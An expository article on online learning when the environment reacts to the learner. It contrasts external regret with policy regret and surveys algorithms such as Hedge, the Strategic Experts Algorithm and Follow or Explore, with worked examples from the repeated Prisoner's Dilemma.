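# Learning in environments that respond to the learner's actions

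## Learners, environments and regret

Online learning is the study of learners that make repeated decisions and improve as they go. After each decision, the learner finds out something about the outcome and can use it to make the next one. There is no separate training period, so the mistakes it makes while learning count towards its performance. Examples include forecasting tomorrow's weather, choosing a route to work and setting the price of a flight.

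The theory belongs partly to statistics and partly to game theory. Its main measure of success is regret, the amount by which the learner did worse than some alternative it could have followed. In *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared the utility of an action with that of the best action in the same state of the world. James Hannan extended the comparison to long sequences of games in 1957. The name "regret" seems to come from John Milnor, and Savage disliked it because he thought it too emotional.

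The phrase "in the same state of the world" causes no problem when the learner's actions do not affect the world. But if a rival retaliates, or a machine breaks from rough handling, a learner that had acted differently would have faced a different world.

### Histories, policies and environments

In each round $t$, the learner takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set, then receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The *history* before round $t$, written $h_{<t}$, is the sequence $a_1 o_1 r_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}$.

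A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after every history. An *environment* $\mu$ gives the probability $\mu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) uses this framework and sets no limit on how far back in the history observations and rewards may depend. For example, a machine may break in round 1,000 because of what the learner did to it in round 3.

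Policy and environment together fix the probability of every history, as a product of alternating factors:

$$P(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\mu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

The learner controls only the $\pi$ factors. But every $\mu$ factor is conditioned on the earlier actions, so changing the policy may also change how the environment behaves from then on.

The *long-run average reward* of a policy in an environment is the limit of $\frac{1}{m}(r_1 + \dots + r_m)$ as $m$ grows. This limit need not exist. If rewards of 0 and 1 come in alternating blocks, each twice as long as the one before, the average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Ryabko and Hutter therefore use an upper and a lower long-run average (the limit superior and limit inferior), which exist for any sequence of rewards. The rewards in any finite stretch of rounds do not affect these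 averages, so a learner can waste the first thousand rounds without lowering its long-run average, as long as it can still reach good reward afterwards.

If the learner knows $\mu$, finding the best policy requires only computation. Learning is needed when $\mu$ is unknown, and then it is much less clear what "best" means, because a policy that suits one environment may do badly in another.

### Passive and reactive environments

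An environment is *passive* if the observations do not depend on the learner's actions, and *reactive* if future observations and rewards depend on what the learner did before. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, by de Farias and Megiddo, gives an example of each. A driver choosing a route to work each morning has a negligible effect on the next day's traffic, so the driver's problem is essentially one of prediction. An airline setting its fares can change the whole market it will face later, so its problem has an element of control as well as prediction.

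In a passive problem, as Poland and Hutter (2005) define it in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, the learner's action affects the loss in the present round but not the later behaviour of the environment. For example, a driver who picks the wrong road arrives late, but the choice does not affect later traffic. Poland and Hutter add that most of the learning theory known at the time concerned passive problems, including regression, classification and standard time-series prediction.

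A learner in a reactive environment is an *active learner*, meaning that its actions determine which data it gets and which situations it faces. (This sense is wider than the usual one in machine learning, where "active learning" usually means that an algorithm chooses which examples a person will label.) An airline that never cuts its fares never finds out how its rivals would respond to a cut. If it does cut them and a price war follows, it has to set fares during that war and can no longer observe how the calm market would have continued.

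### Experts, feedback and adversaries

One way to learn is to keep hypotheses about the environment and plan with them. A Bayesian mixture, for instance, is an average of candidate environments weighted by their probability. The other way, which dominates the theory of regret, does not describe the environment. The learner has a list of $N$ *experts*, which are strategies that recommend an action based on the history. In each round the learner picks one expert and follows its recommendation. An expert may be a human forecaster, a program or a constant rule such as "always take the motorway". Their advice need not be good. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) allows experts to copy one another and to have no knowledge of the subject.

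Poland and Hutter compare the guarantees available for a learner with hypotheses and for a learner with experts. Guarantees for the learner with hypotheses usually assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. The learner with experts needs no such assumption, but it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best expert on its list, and that expert may do badly.

The literature on experts mostly uses losses instead of rewards. When rewards are between 0 and 1, we can define the loss as one minus the reward. We write $\ell_t(i)$ for the loss of expert $i$'s recommendation in round $t$.

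Which losses the learner sees matters a great deal. Under *full feedback* it sees the losses of all $N$ experts after each round. Under *bandit feedback* it sees only the loss of the action it took, like a gambler who learns only the payout of the slot machine he played. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's book gives the example of a program that must assign one of ten labels to each item. If the program then learns the correct label, it can work out how each of the ten guesses would have fared. If it learns only that its guess was wrong, nine possibilities remain. Bandit feedback does not by itself make an environment reactive. The driver who hears no traffic report knows only the delay on the road taken, but that choice of road did not affect the delays on the others.

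Theorists call the source of the losses an *adversary* because they want guarantees that hold in the worst case, but it need not be hostile or even a person. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) briefly gives the usual definitions of two kinds. An *oblivious adversary* chooses the whole sequence of losses in advance, while an *adaptive adversary* may choose the losses of round $t$ based on the learner's actions up to round $t-1$. An oblivious adversary corresponds to a passive environment and an adaptive one to a reactive environment.

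Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, use one definition for both oblivious and adaptive adversaries. The adversary chooses a list of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ before the first round, where $f_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ is the learner's loss in round $t$ if its actions so far were $a_1, \dots, a_t$. The adversary is oblivious if $f_t$ depends only on its last argument. Because $f_t$ is defined even for sequences of actions that the learner never played, it determines what the learner's loss would have been if it had acted differently.

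### External regret

*External regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert, with the environment's recorded moves held fixed. If $i_t$ is the expert that the learner followed in round $t$, then after $T$ rounds

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i_t) \;-\; \min_{1 \le i \le N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i).$$

When actions earn payoffs instead of incurring losses, regret is the best action's payoff minus the learner's, as in *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2006). If the learner chooses at random, the guarantees below apply to its expected regret.

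The benchmark is the single expert that performs best over all rounds in hindsight. Orabona justifies a fixed benchmark by starting with data drawn independently from one distribution. The best policy is then a single fixed prediction, so it makes sense to compare the learner with it. For arbitrary data, the choice is partly a convention, and other benchmarks are possible, including ones that change over time.

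A learner has *no regret* if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that $R_T/T$ has a limit of at most zero. In the long run, its average loss is then at most negligibly higher than the best expert's. No deterministic learner can achieve this against every adversary. Orabona gives an example with two experts, in which an adversary that can predict the learner's choice assigns a loss of 1 to the expert the learner is about to follow and 0 to the other. After $T$ rounds the learner has lost $T$, while the better expert has lost at most $T/2$. The learner can avoid this by choosing at random, provided the adversary doesn't know the current draw, though it may know every earlier one.

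### Exponential weighting

Arora, Hazan and Kale begin with an example in which $N$ experts predict each morning whether a share price will rise or fall, and a wrong call costs the learner a dollar. Following the majority doesn't help, because the majority may be wrong every day. If the learner gives more weight to experts with better records and follows the weighted majority, it makes roughly twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Choosing an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, removes the factor of two.

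In its exponential form, due to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire under the name Hedge, the method works as follows:

1. Give every expert $i$ the weight $w_i = 1$.
2. In each round, follow expert $i$ with probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$.
3. When the losses come in, multiply each $w_i$ by $e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}$, where $\eta > 0$ is a fixed learning rate. Return to step 2.

The analysis tracks the total weight, which starts at $N$. Let $\bar\ell_t$ be the learner's expected loss in round $t$. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma), step 3 multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-\eta \bar\ell_t + \eta^2/8}$. A learner that loses a lot therefore drives the total weight down fast. The total can never fall below the weight of any one expert, though, and expert $i$ ends with weight $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is its total loss. Writing $\bar L$ for the learner's total expected loss and putting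 the two facts together gives

$$e^{-\eta L_i} \;\le\; N e^{-\eta \bar L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar L - L_i \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large because the learner is slow to drop bad experts, while a large $\eta$ makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The two terms balance at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and the expected regret is then at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) quotes the result in this form from the textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

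With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.043, so an expert's weight falls by about 4% in a round where it takes the full loss of 1. The regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. Over a million rounds, the bound rises to about 1,073 in total but falls to about 0.001 per round. With 1,000 experts instead of ten, the bound for 10,000 rounds rises only from 107 to 186.

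This choice of $\eta$ requires the learner to know $T$ in advance. A learner that doesn't know $T$ can use a learning rate that shrinks as $2\sqrt{\ln N / t}$. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) notes that the regret is then at most $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ at every $T$ simultaneously. This bound is about 1.4 times the bound for known $T$.

Regret bounds are larger under bandit feedback. For EXP3, the standard adaptation of exponential weighting to that setting, Arora, Dekel and Tewari cite a bound of $\sqrt{7TN\ln N}$ when each expert is a single constant action. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,270, nearly twelve times the bound for full feedback. The average regret per round still goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

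### One record for every expert

Under full feedback, extra experts add little regret because the learner updates all of them in step 3, even though it follows only one per round. If the learner followed the third forecaster on Tuesday and it rained, it can also check the seventh forecaster's prediction against that rain. One record of events is enough to score every expert, including those the learner never followed.

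Exponential weighting keeps its guarantee even when events depend on what the learner does. Arora, Hazan and Kale stress that their analysis places no restriction on the sequence of losses, which may depend even on the learner's current weights. The bound on external regret therefore holds for the airline as well as the driver. Low regret implies that the driver would have saved very little time by keeping to the best single route from the start, but it supports no such conclusion for the airline.

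If the learner had taken action $i$ in every round, it would have lost $\sum_t f_t(i, i, \dots, i)$. External regret instead uses $\sum_t f_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, i)$, where $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the actions the learner actually took. Arora, Dekel and Tewari call this a "peculiar situation" in which the adversary reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. The two sums are equal when the adversary is oblivious, but can differ greatly when it is adaptive. The measure that uses the first sum is called policy regret.

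For the same reason, it is doubtful whether the learner can score the experts it did not follow. Poland and Hutter point out that feedback in a reactive environment is not necessarily valid for these experts, since the learner knows how an expert would have done only where the learner's past actions happen to agree with that expert's advice. The abstract of a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, *Online Learning in Reactive Environments*, lists financial markets, healthcare and social networks as settings where this difficulty arises.

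Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, points out that the classical benchmarks rely on the unstated assumption that the recorded events would have been the same if the learner had acted differently. This assumption is false in a reactive environment.

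## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose the learner earns 5 if it defects while the opponent cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the opponent defects. Defecting earns the learner more in that round whatever the opponent does, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

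If the same players meet many times, the opponent can base its moves on what the learner did earlier. Tit-for-tat, a simple strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. A learner that always cooperates earns 300.

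External regret ranks these two learners the other way round:

| Learner | Opponent's recorded moves | Learner's total | Best fixed action on that record | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | cooperates once, then defects 99 times | 104 | defect, 104 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | cooperates 100 times | 300 | defect, 500 | 200 |

No learner could have earned that 500, because tit-for-tat does not cooperate 100 times with a player who keeps defecting. (Policy regret, which counts the opponent's response, is 196 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.)

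### Why a learner with no regret defects

Any learner with no external regret ends up defecting in almost every round. Suppose it cooperates in $K$ of the $T$ rounds. With the opponent's moves held fixed, defecting in those rounds would have earned it 2 more whenever the opponent cooperated and 1 more whenever the opponent defected. Its external regret is therefore between $K$ and $2K$. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, so does $K$, and the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates goes to zero. This holds against every opponent, including one that would have rewarded cooperation forever.

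Suppose a learner uses exponential weighting with two experts, "always cooperate" and "always defect", for 10,000 rounds. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ is about 59, or 294 in the original payoffs. So the learner cooperates in at most 294 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat cooperates at most once more than the learner does, so the learner earns at most about 1.12 per round, compared with 3 if it had always cooperated.

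*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) described this failure. It also considered a more patient opponent, which cooperates for a long time and stops only if the learner does not start cooperating too. A standard experts algorithm learns to defect against this opponent as well, because it scores each expert on single rounds and so cannot connect the opponent's cooperation with its own earlier moves.

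### The Strategic Experts Algorithm

De Farias and Megiddo made two changes. Their Strategic Experts Algorithm follows the chosen expert for a whole *phase* of several rounds, and it scores an expert only on the rewards it earned while the algorithm was following it. For each expert $e$, the algorithm stores the number of phases $N_e$ in which it has followed $e$ and the average reward $M_e$ from those phases. It works as follows:

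1. Set $N_e = M_e = 0$ for every expert, and start with phase $i = 1$.
2. With probability $1/i$, explore by picking an expert uniformly at random. Otherwise exploit by picking an expert with the highest $M_e$, breaking ties at random.
3. Increase $N_e$ by 1 for the chosen expert and follow its advice for the next $N_e$ rounds. Let $\tilde R$ be the average reward in these rounds, and replace $M_e$ by
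$$M_e + \frac{2}{N_e+1}\,(\tilde R - M_e).$$
4. Increase $i$ by 1 and return to step 2.

The factor $2/(N_e+1)$ makes $M_e$ the plain average over all rounds in which the algorithm followed expert $e$. The expert's phases last $1, 2, \dots, N_e$ rounds, which add up to $N_e(N_e+1)/2$. The newest phase contributes $N_e$ of these rounds, so its share is

$$\frac{N_e}{N_e(N_e+1)/2} = \frac{2}{N_e+1}.$$

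For example, an expert's third phase contributes three of its six rounds and gets weight 1/2.

Tit-for-tat shows why the phases need to grow. When the algorithm switches from cooperating to defecting, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so a phase of $n$ rounds averages $1 + 4/n$. When it switches back, it earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, for an average of $3 - 3/n$. One-round phases are misleading because defecting averages 5 and cooperating averages 0. With three-round phases, defecting is still ahead, 2.33 to 2. With four-round phases, cooperating is ahead, 2.25 to 2, and its lead grows as the phases get longer.

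De Farias and Megiddo prove two guarantees. The first needs no assumption about the opponent. Writing $M(s)$ for the algorithm's average reward over the first $s$ rounds and $M_e(i)$ for the value of $M_e$ after phase $i$, they show that with probability 1

$$\liminf_{s\to\infty} M(s) \;\ge\; \max_e \,\liminf_{i\to\infty} M_e(i).$$

In the long run, the algorithm earns at least as much as the best expert earned in the rounds when the algorithm was following it.

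To see why, consider an expert whose average stays clearly below the best one. The algorithm follows it only when exploring, which takes up a vanishing share of phases. The expert's phases are also short, since their length depends on how often the algorithm has chosen it, so they account for very few rounds. An expert whose average keeps rising and falling is a harder case, but its average covers all its past rounds, so the average can fall substantially only after a number of new phases proportional to the number the expert has already had. While its average is below the leader's, the expert gets new phases only from exploration, which is too rare to supply many.

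This guarantee is useful if one of the experts plays a maximin strategy, which secures the highest reward a player can be sure of against any opponent. The algorithm then earns at least that much in the long run. But an expert may still have done badly only because the algorithm's earlier moves had provoked the opponent into retaliating.

### Flexible opponents

The second guarantee compares the algorithm with what each expert would have earned if followed from the start. For this, de Farias and Megiddo assume that the opponent is *flexible*. An opponent is flexible with respect to expert $e$ if there are constants $\mu_e$, $c$ and $\tau > 1/4$ such that, after every possible history and for every number of rounds $n$,

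$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\bar r_n - \mu_e\,\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{c}{n^{\tau}},$$

where $\bar r_n$ is the average reward from following $e$ for the next $n$ rounds. In other words, each expert has a long-run value that does not depend on what happened before, and the learner can estimate it by following the expert for long enough. How long is enough does not depend on the history either.

Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to both constant experts. From any history, cooperating for $n$ rounds earns an average within $3/n$ of 3, and defecting earns an average within $4/n$ of 1. The condition therefore holds with $\tau = 1$ and $c = 4$.

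Many other opponents are also flexible. De Farias and Megiddo give the example of a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. It chooses its action with probabilities that depend on its current state, then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the outcome of the round. If the expert is also a finite automaton, the pair of states forms a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. The opponent is flexible if this chain has a single recurrent class, meaning it ends up in the same set of states wherever it starts. More states can slow learning but do not change the limit.

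The condition on the chain rules out some simple automata. The "grim trigger" opponent cooperates until the learner first defects and then defects for ever. It has only two states, but if the learner always cooperates from some round on, the opponent stays in the state it is in at that round. The learner then earns 3 per round if it has never defected and 0 if it has, so no single value $\mu_e$ fits both cases.

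If the opponent is flexible with respect to every expert, then with probability 1

$$\liminf_{s\to\infty} M(s) \;\ge\; \max_e \mu_e .$$

The proof shows that each $M_e$ converges to $\mu_e$ and then applies the first guarantee. Because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, the algorithm explores infinitely often and follows every expert in infinitely many phases of growing length. As the phases lengthen, the effect of earlier moves on the opponent matters less within each phase. The errors shrink fast enough for their fourth powers to have a finite sum, so only finitely many errors exceed any given size. The algorithm's long-run average against tit-for-tat is therefore at least 3.

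Some condition on the opponent is unavoidable. To show this, de Farias and Megiddo use Matching Pennies, in which both players choose heads or tails, and the learner loses 1 if the choices match and wins 1 if they differ. Suppose the opponent has a secret string of $s$ heads and tails and plays at random for the first $s$ rounds. If the learner's choices in those rounds match the secret string, the opponent plays tails in every later round. Otherwise, it keeps playing at random. Each expert plays its own string for the first $s$ rounds and heads after that.

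An expert with the right string wins 1 in every round after the first $s$, while any other expert averages 0. But the learner gets only one attempt, and the opponent's random moves contain no information about the string. If the string has 20 symbols and the opponent drew it at random, the learner has about one chance in a million of guessing it. No experts algorithm can therefore guarantee as much as the best expert would have won against this opponent.

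In their later paper on exploration, de Farias and Megiddo conclude that in some environments every non-trivial learner must make such "fatal mistakes", so they are not necessarily a weakness of the algorithm. The paper replaces flexibility with a one-sided condition. An expert's *$\tau$-value* is the largest $\mu$ for which its expected average reward over the next $n$ rounds is at least $\mu - c/n^\tau$ after every history. Against the grim-trigger opponent, "always cooperate" has value 0, because it earns nothing once the learner has defected, and "always defect" has value 1. The algorithm still matches the best value, but it can now do so while spending the whole game in mutual defection.

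Flexibility also excludes some opponents that are trying to cooperate. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) discusses fictitious play, a classical learning rule that chooses the best response to how often the other player has taken each action so far. Suppose both players score only when their actions match, and the learner has played one action for 1,000 rounds. If it then tries another action, a partner using fictitious play won't switch until the learner has played the new action more often than the old one, which takes another 1,000 rounds. A trial of 500 rounds earns nothing, although the new action would do well in the long run. The length of a fair trial grows with the number of rounds already played, so no fixed $c$ and $\tau$ will work.

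Loftin and Oliehoek then ask whether a weaker condition is enough. They call a partner *open-ended* if committing to an expert for ever gives the same long-run average payoff from every history, however long it takes to get there. Fictitious play meets this condition in all fully cooperative games with finitely many actions. But they prove that no algorithm does as well as the best expert against every open-ended partner. The partner can keep increasing how long the learner must commit before it settles down, so no trial is ever long enough. In a game with $N \ge 3$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, such a partner can hold any learner's average below the best expert's by an amount arbitrarily close to $\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$, which is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten. The learner must therefore be able to recover from its mistakes within some limited time, not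 just eventually.

### How much to explore

Exploring with probability $1/i$ is enough for the limit theorems, but it can be extremely slow. Suppose the algorithm plays tit-for-tat and happens to try the defector in phase 1. The defector earns 5, so the algorithm then tries the cooperator only in exploration phases. The cooperator's first three phases last one, two and three rounds. If each comes after a defection, their total payoffs are 0, 3 and 6 respectively. The cooperator's average exceeds the defector's only after the third phase, when it reaches 1.5 and the defector's is barely above 1. The expected number of times the algorithm has tried the cooperator reaches three only at phase 616. By then it will have spent about 188,000 rounds following the defector.

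The paper on exploration shows that this slowness is general. With probability $1/i$, the number of phases needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, and also as the number of experts grows. De Farias and Megiddo analyse several alternatives:

- **Explore first, then exploit.** The number of phases needed is only polynomial in the inverse of the permitted error, and grows with the number of experts $r$ as $r^{1.5}$. But the learner must fix its target accuracy in advance and can't react if the opponent changes after exploration ends.
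- **Explore with probability $i^{-\alpha}$, where $0 < \alpha < 1$.** This keeps the guarantee in the limit and also needs only polynomially many phases. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the number grows roughly as the fifth power of the inverse error. In the tit-for-tat example, the third trial of the cooperator comes on average by phase 18, after fewer than 130 rounds.
- **Explore at a constant rate.** The learner keeps checking for changes in the opponent, but its long-run reward stays slightly below the best value. A lower rate makes the gap smaller.
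- **Use phases of constant length $L$.** Learning takes less time, and with either explore-first or constant-rate exploration the number of phases grows only linearly with the number of experts. The learner can no longer be sure of more than the best value minus $c/L^\tau$, because every phase may begin with the after-effects of the previous one.

Exploring less often increases the learner's reward if it has already found the best expert, but reduces it if the learner has not found that expert or if the opponent has changed. De Farias and Megiddo's bounds quantify this trade-off, though the best exploration rate depends on the opponent.

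### Follow or Explore

The Strategic Experts Algorithm has a finite list of experts, and its original analysis gives no rate of convergence. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives a convergence rate for an algorithm called Follow or Explore, which allows a countably infinite list, such as one expert for every computer program.

An infinite list can't give equal weight to every expert, so expert $i$ gets a prior weight $w_i > 0$, with all weights adding up to at most 1. The algorithm handles decision $t$ as follows:

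1. With probability $t^{-1/4}$, it explores by drawing an expert according to the prior weights. Otherwise it follows the *perturbed leader*, the expert with the lowest score after the algorithm subtracts random noise. The score combines estimated past loss with a penalty of $\ln(1/w_i)$.
2. It gives the chosen expert control for $B_t$ rounds, where $B_t$ is $t^{1/16}$ rounded down.
3. If it was exploring, it divides the observed loss by the probability of having drawn that expert and adds the result to the expert's estimated loss. If it was not exploring, it discards the observation.

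The division in step 3 makes the estimates correct on average. If the algorithm observes an expert's loss once in 100 decisions, it counts that loss 100 times. But for an expert with a tiny prior weight, a single observation could produce an enormous estimate. Poland and Hutter therefore bar expert $i$ until decision $w_i^{-16}$, which also keeps the number of available experts finite at every decision.

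Step 2 lets the algorithm discover cooperation. After a defection, two rounds of cooperating with tit-for-tat earn $0 + 3$, while two more rounds of defecting earn $1 + 1$. But $t^{1/16}$ reaches 2 only at decision 65,536. Until then, each expert controls a single round at a time, so the algorithm is as short-sighted as a standard one. With a finite list and equal weights, Poland and Hutter allow faster growth, $t^{1/8}$, which reaches 2 at decision 256.

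For losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee after $T$ rounds is

$$L_T \;\le\; L_T^{(i)} + O\!\left(w_i^{-22} + \ln(1/w_i)\; T^{9/10}\right)$$

for every expert $i$, both in expectation and with high probability. The average regret per round shrinks as $T^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter can improve the exponent from $9/10$ to anything above $2/3$, at the cost of a larger power of $1/w_i$.

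The improvement comes from an argument that Poland sets out in full in *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits*. Poland compares the perturbed leader, which draws new noise at each decision, with an imaginary learner that draws noise once and keeps it. Both have the same expected loss at each decision. The imaginary learner never plays, so the adversary can't react to it, and the simpler analysis for oblivious adversaries applies. For a finite list of experts and one-round decisions, this gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ if the learner learns only from its exploration rounds. Using every observation reduces the regret to order $\sqrt T$, but the learner must then know how likely it was to make each choice, or estimate this by computationally intensive simulation.

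In the bound above, $L_T^{(i)}$ is the loss of expert $i$ on the history that the algorithm actually produced. An early mistake that ruins the environment ruins it for the expert too, so the bound may hold even though the algorithm and all the experts do badly. The longer periods of control are meant to bring this loss close to what the expert would have had on its own. According to Poland and Hutter, this works when the best expert can bring the environment into an optimal state within a fixed number of steps, as it can with tit-for-tat. It may fail if recovery takes ever longer. In one of their examples, a learner punished at time $t$ must behave well for $t$ rounds in a row to be released, and Follow or Explore almost surely ends up punished for good because it explores too often. According to Loftin and Oliehoek, the algorithm's guarantee covers opponents for which the length of a fair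 trial grows more slowly than roughly the fourth root of the number of rounds played so far.

### Why the bound is useless for large classes

If there is one expert for every computer program, weighted by $2^{-\text{length}}$ with length in bits, Follow or Explore does asymptotically at least as well as any computable strategy on the actual history. Poland and Hutter point out that this means little in practice, because a good strategy for a moderately complex task might take only 500 bits to write down and would still have a prior weight of $2^{-500}$.

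The term $w_i^{-22}$ in the bound is then $2^{11{,}000}$, a number with more than 3,300 digits. Since the total loss over $T$ rounds can't exceed $T$, the bound is trivial until $T$ is about that large. The algorithm would not add the strategy to its list before decision $2^{8{,}000}$. Under full feedback, where the learner can score every expert in every round, regret bounds typically depend instead on $\ln(1/w_i)$, which is about 347 here.

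Poland and Hutter think that in most cases the algorithm would not do much better in practice than its bound suggests. They call it "too defensive" because it keeps testing an expert even when there is already good evidence that the expert is bad. The exploration rate is still 10% at decision 10,000 and about 3% at decision one million. They consider this acceptable only if all the experts are good to begin with.

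### Simulations against a Bayesian planner

With a short list of simple experts, Follow or Explore does learn in a reasonable time. In their comparison of universal learners, Poland and Hutter tested it on five repeated games with two actions per player. They gave it 16 experts, one for each way of choosing an action based on both players' moves in the previous round. The simulations used a faster variant that learns from every decision and whose periods of control grow as $t^{0.24}$, reaching about seven rounds by the end of a game. They ran each game with this learner ten times, for 20,000 rounds each time.

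The other learner was a small version of AIXI, a Bayesian agent that averages over hypotheses about its environment and plans ahead. Its hypotheses covered all opponents whose next move depends only on the previous round, possibly with some randomness. It normally looked eight rounds ahead.

The opponents included two harder versions of tit-for-tat, "two-tit-for-tat" and "three-tit-for-tat", which start by defecting and cooperate only after the learner has cooperated two or three times in a row. Poland and Hutter also used Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest reward but defecting is safer, and Chicken, in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. They describe Chicken as two co-authors who each hope the other will write the paper. If neither does, both get nothing. A "stubborn" opponent in Chicken cooperates only after the learner has defected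 three times in a row.

| Game and opponent | Follow or Explore | AIXI-type planner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, three-tit-for-tat | learns to cooperate | does not learn to cooperate |
| Stag Hunt, two-tit-for-tat | learns to cooperate | learns only if it looks nine rounds ahead |
| Stag Hunt, three-tit-for-tat | learns to cooperate | does not learn, even looking nine rounds ahead |
| Chicken, stubborn opponent | becomes the dominant defector | gives in and cooperates |

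The planner was much faster where it succeeded. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and two-tit-for-tat after a few exploratory moves. It failed against three-tit-for-tat because it underestimated the benefit of trying three cooperative moves in a row. Its current beliefs gave this sequence a low probability of paying off, so it would have had to count the benefits over a much longer future to choose it. The computation needed for this grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Follow or Explore tries experts at random, so it does not need to predict a benefit from an expert before trying it.

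The results changed when the learners played each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of Follow or Explore usually ended in mutual defection, and so did Follow or Explore against the planner. In Stag Hunt, both pairings reached mutual cooperation in almost half the runs. In Chicken, the planner usually won because Follow or Explore plays almost at random at first. The planner quickly learned to defect, and Follow or Explore's best reply was then to cooperate. Given these results, Poland and Hutter doubt that any single balance between exploration and exploitation is best against every opponent.

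None of the guarantees for flexible opponents covers these pairings, because each learner's opponent is also learning from the whole history. A larger comparison suggests that the rule for choosing experts matters a great deal here. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) tested 25 algorithms against one another across the different kinds of repeated two-player, two-action game. Only one, called S++, was among the best on all their performance measures at every game length. It maintains an estimate of the average payoff it might achieve and chooses among the experts that could reach that payoff.

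Crandall and colleagues also tested more traditional rules for selecting among the same rich set of experts, including de Farias and Megiddo's method of exploring and exploiting in phases. These rules ranked among the top two algorithms by payoff in far fewer combinations of game and partner than S++ did. The researchers attribute much of the difference to what they call loyalty, meaning that S++ tends to keep cooperating once both players are cooperating. A learner that explores at random will sometimes defect against a cooperating partner. Tit-for-tat defects in return for only as many rounds as the learner did, but a partner that is still learning may learn to stop cooperating.

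## An adversary that remembers the last few moves

De Farias and Megiddo's guarantee for flexible opponents requires every expert to have a stable long-run value, which many environments don't provide. For example, a shop's customers may react to its recent prices while demand also rises and falls for unrelated reasons. Another line of work lets the losses change arbitrarily from round to round but limits how far back the environment's memory goes.

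### Policy regret

Let $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ again be the learner's loss in round $t$ after the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. External regret and policy regret compare the learner's total loss with two different benchmarks:

$$\text{external regret} \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},i)$$

$$\text{policy regret} \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(i,\dots,i)$$

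Only the second benchmark accounts for how the adversary would have responded to action $i$. If the learner chooses at random, both benchmarks use expected losses.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced the name "policy regret" in 2012, but Neri Merhav and three colleagues had already used the comparison in 2002 for learners with full feedback. They had found an algorithm whose policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ against adversaries with limited memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari credit that work but note that it was not explicit about what is wrong with external regret.

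A learner can lower its external regret without lowering its loss. Arora, Dekel and Tewari say that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Whenever the learner plays A, both actions have a loss of 1 in the next round, and whenever it plays B, both have a loss of 0. A learner that always plays A loses 1 in every round except the first. B has the same loss as A in each of those rounds, so the learner's external regret is zero. But if the learner had always played B, it would have lost nothing, so its policy regret is $T-1$.

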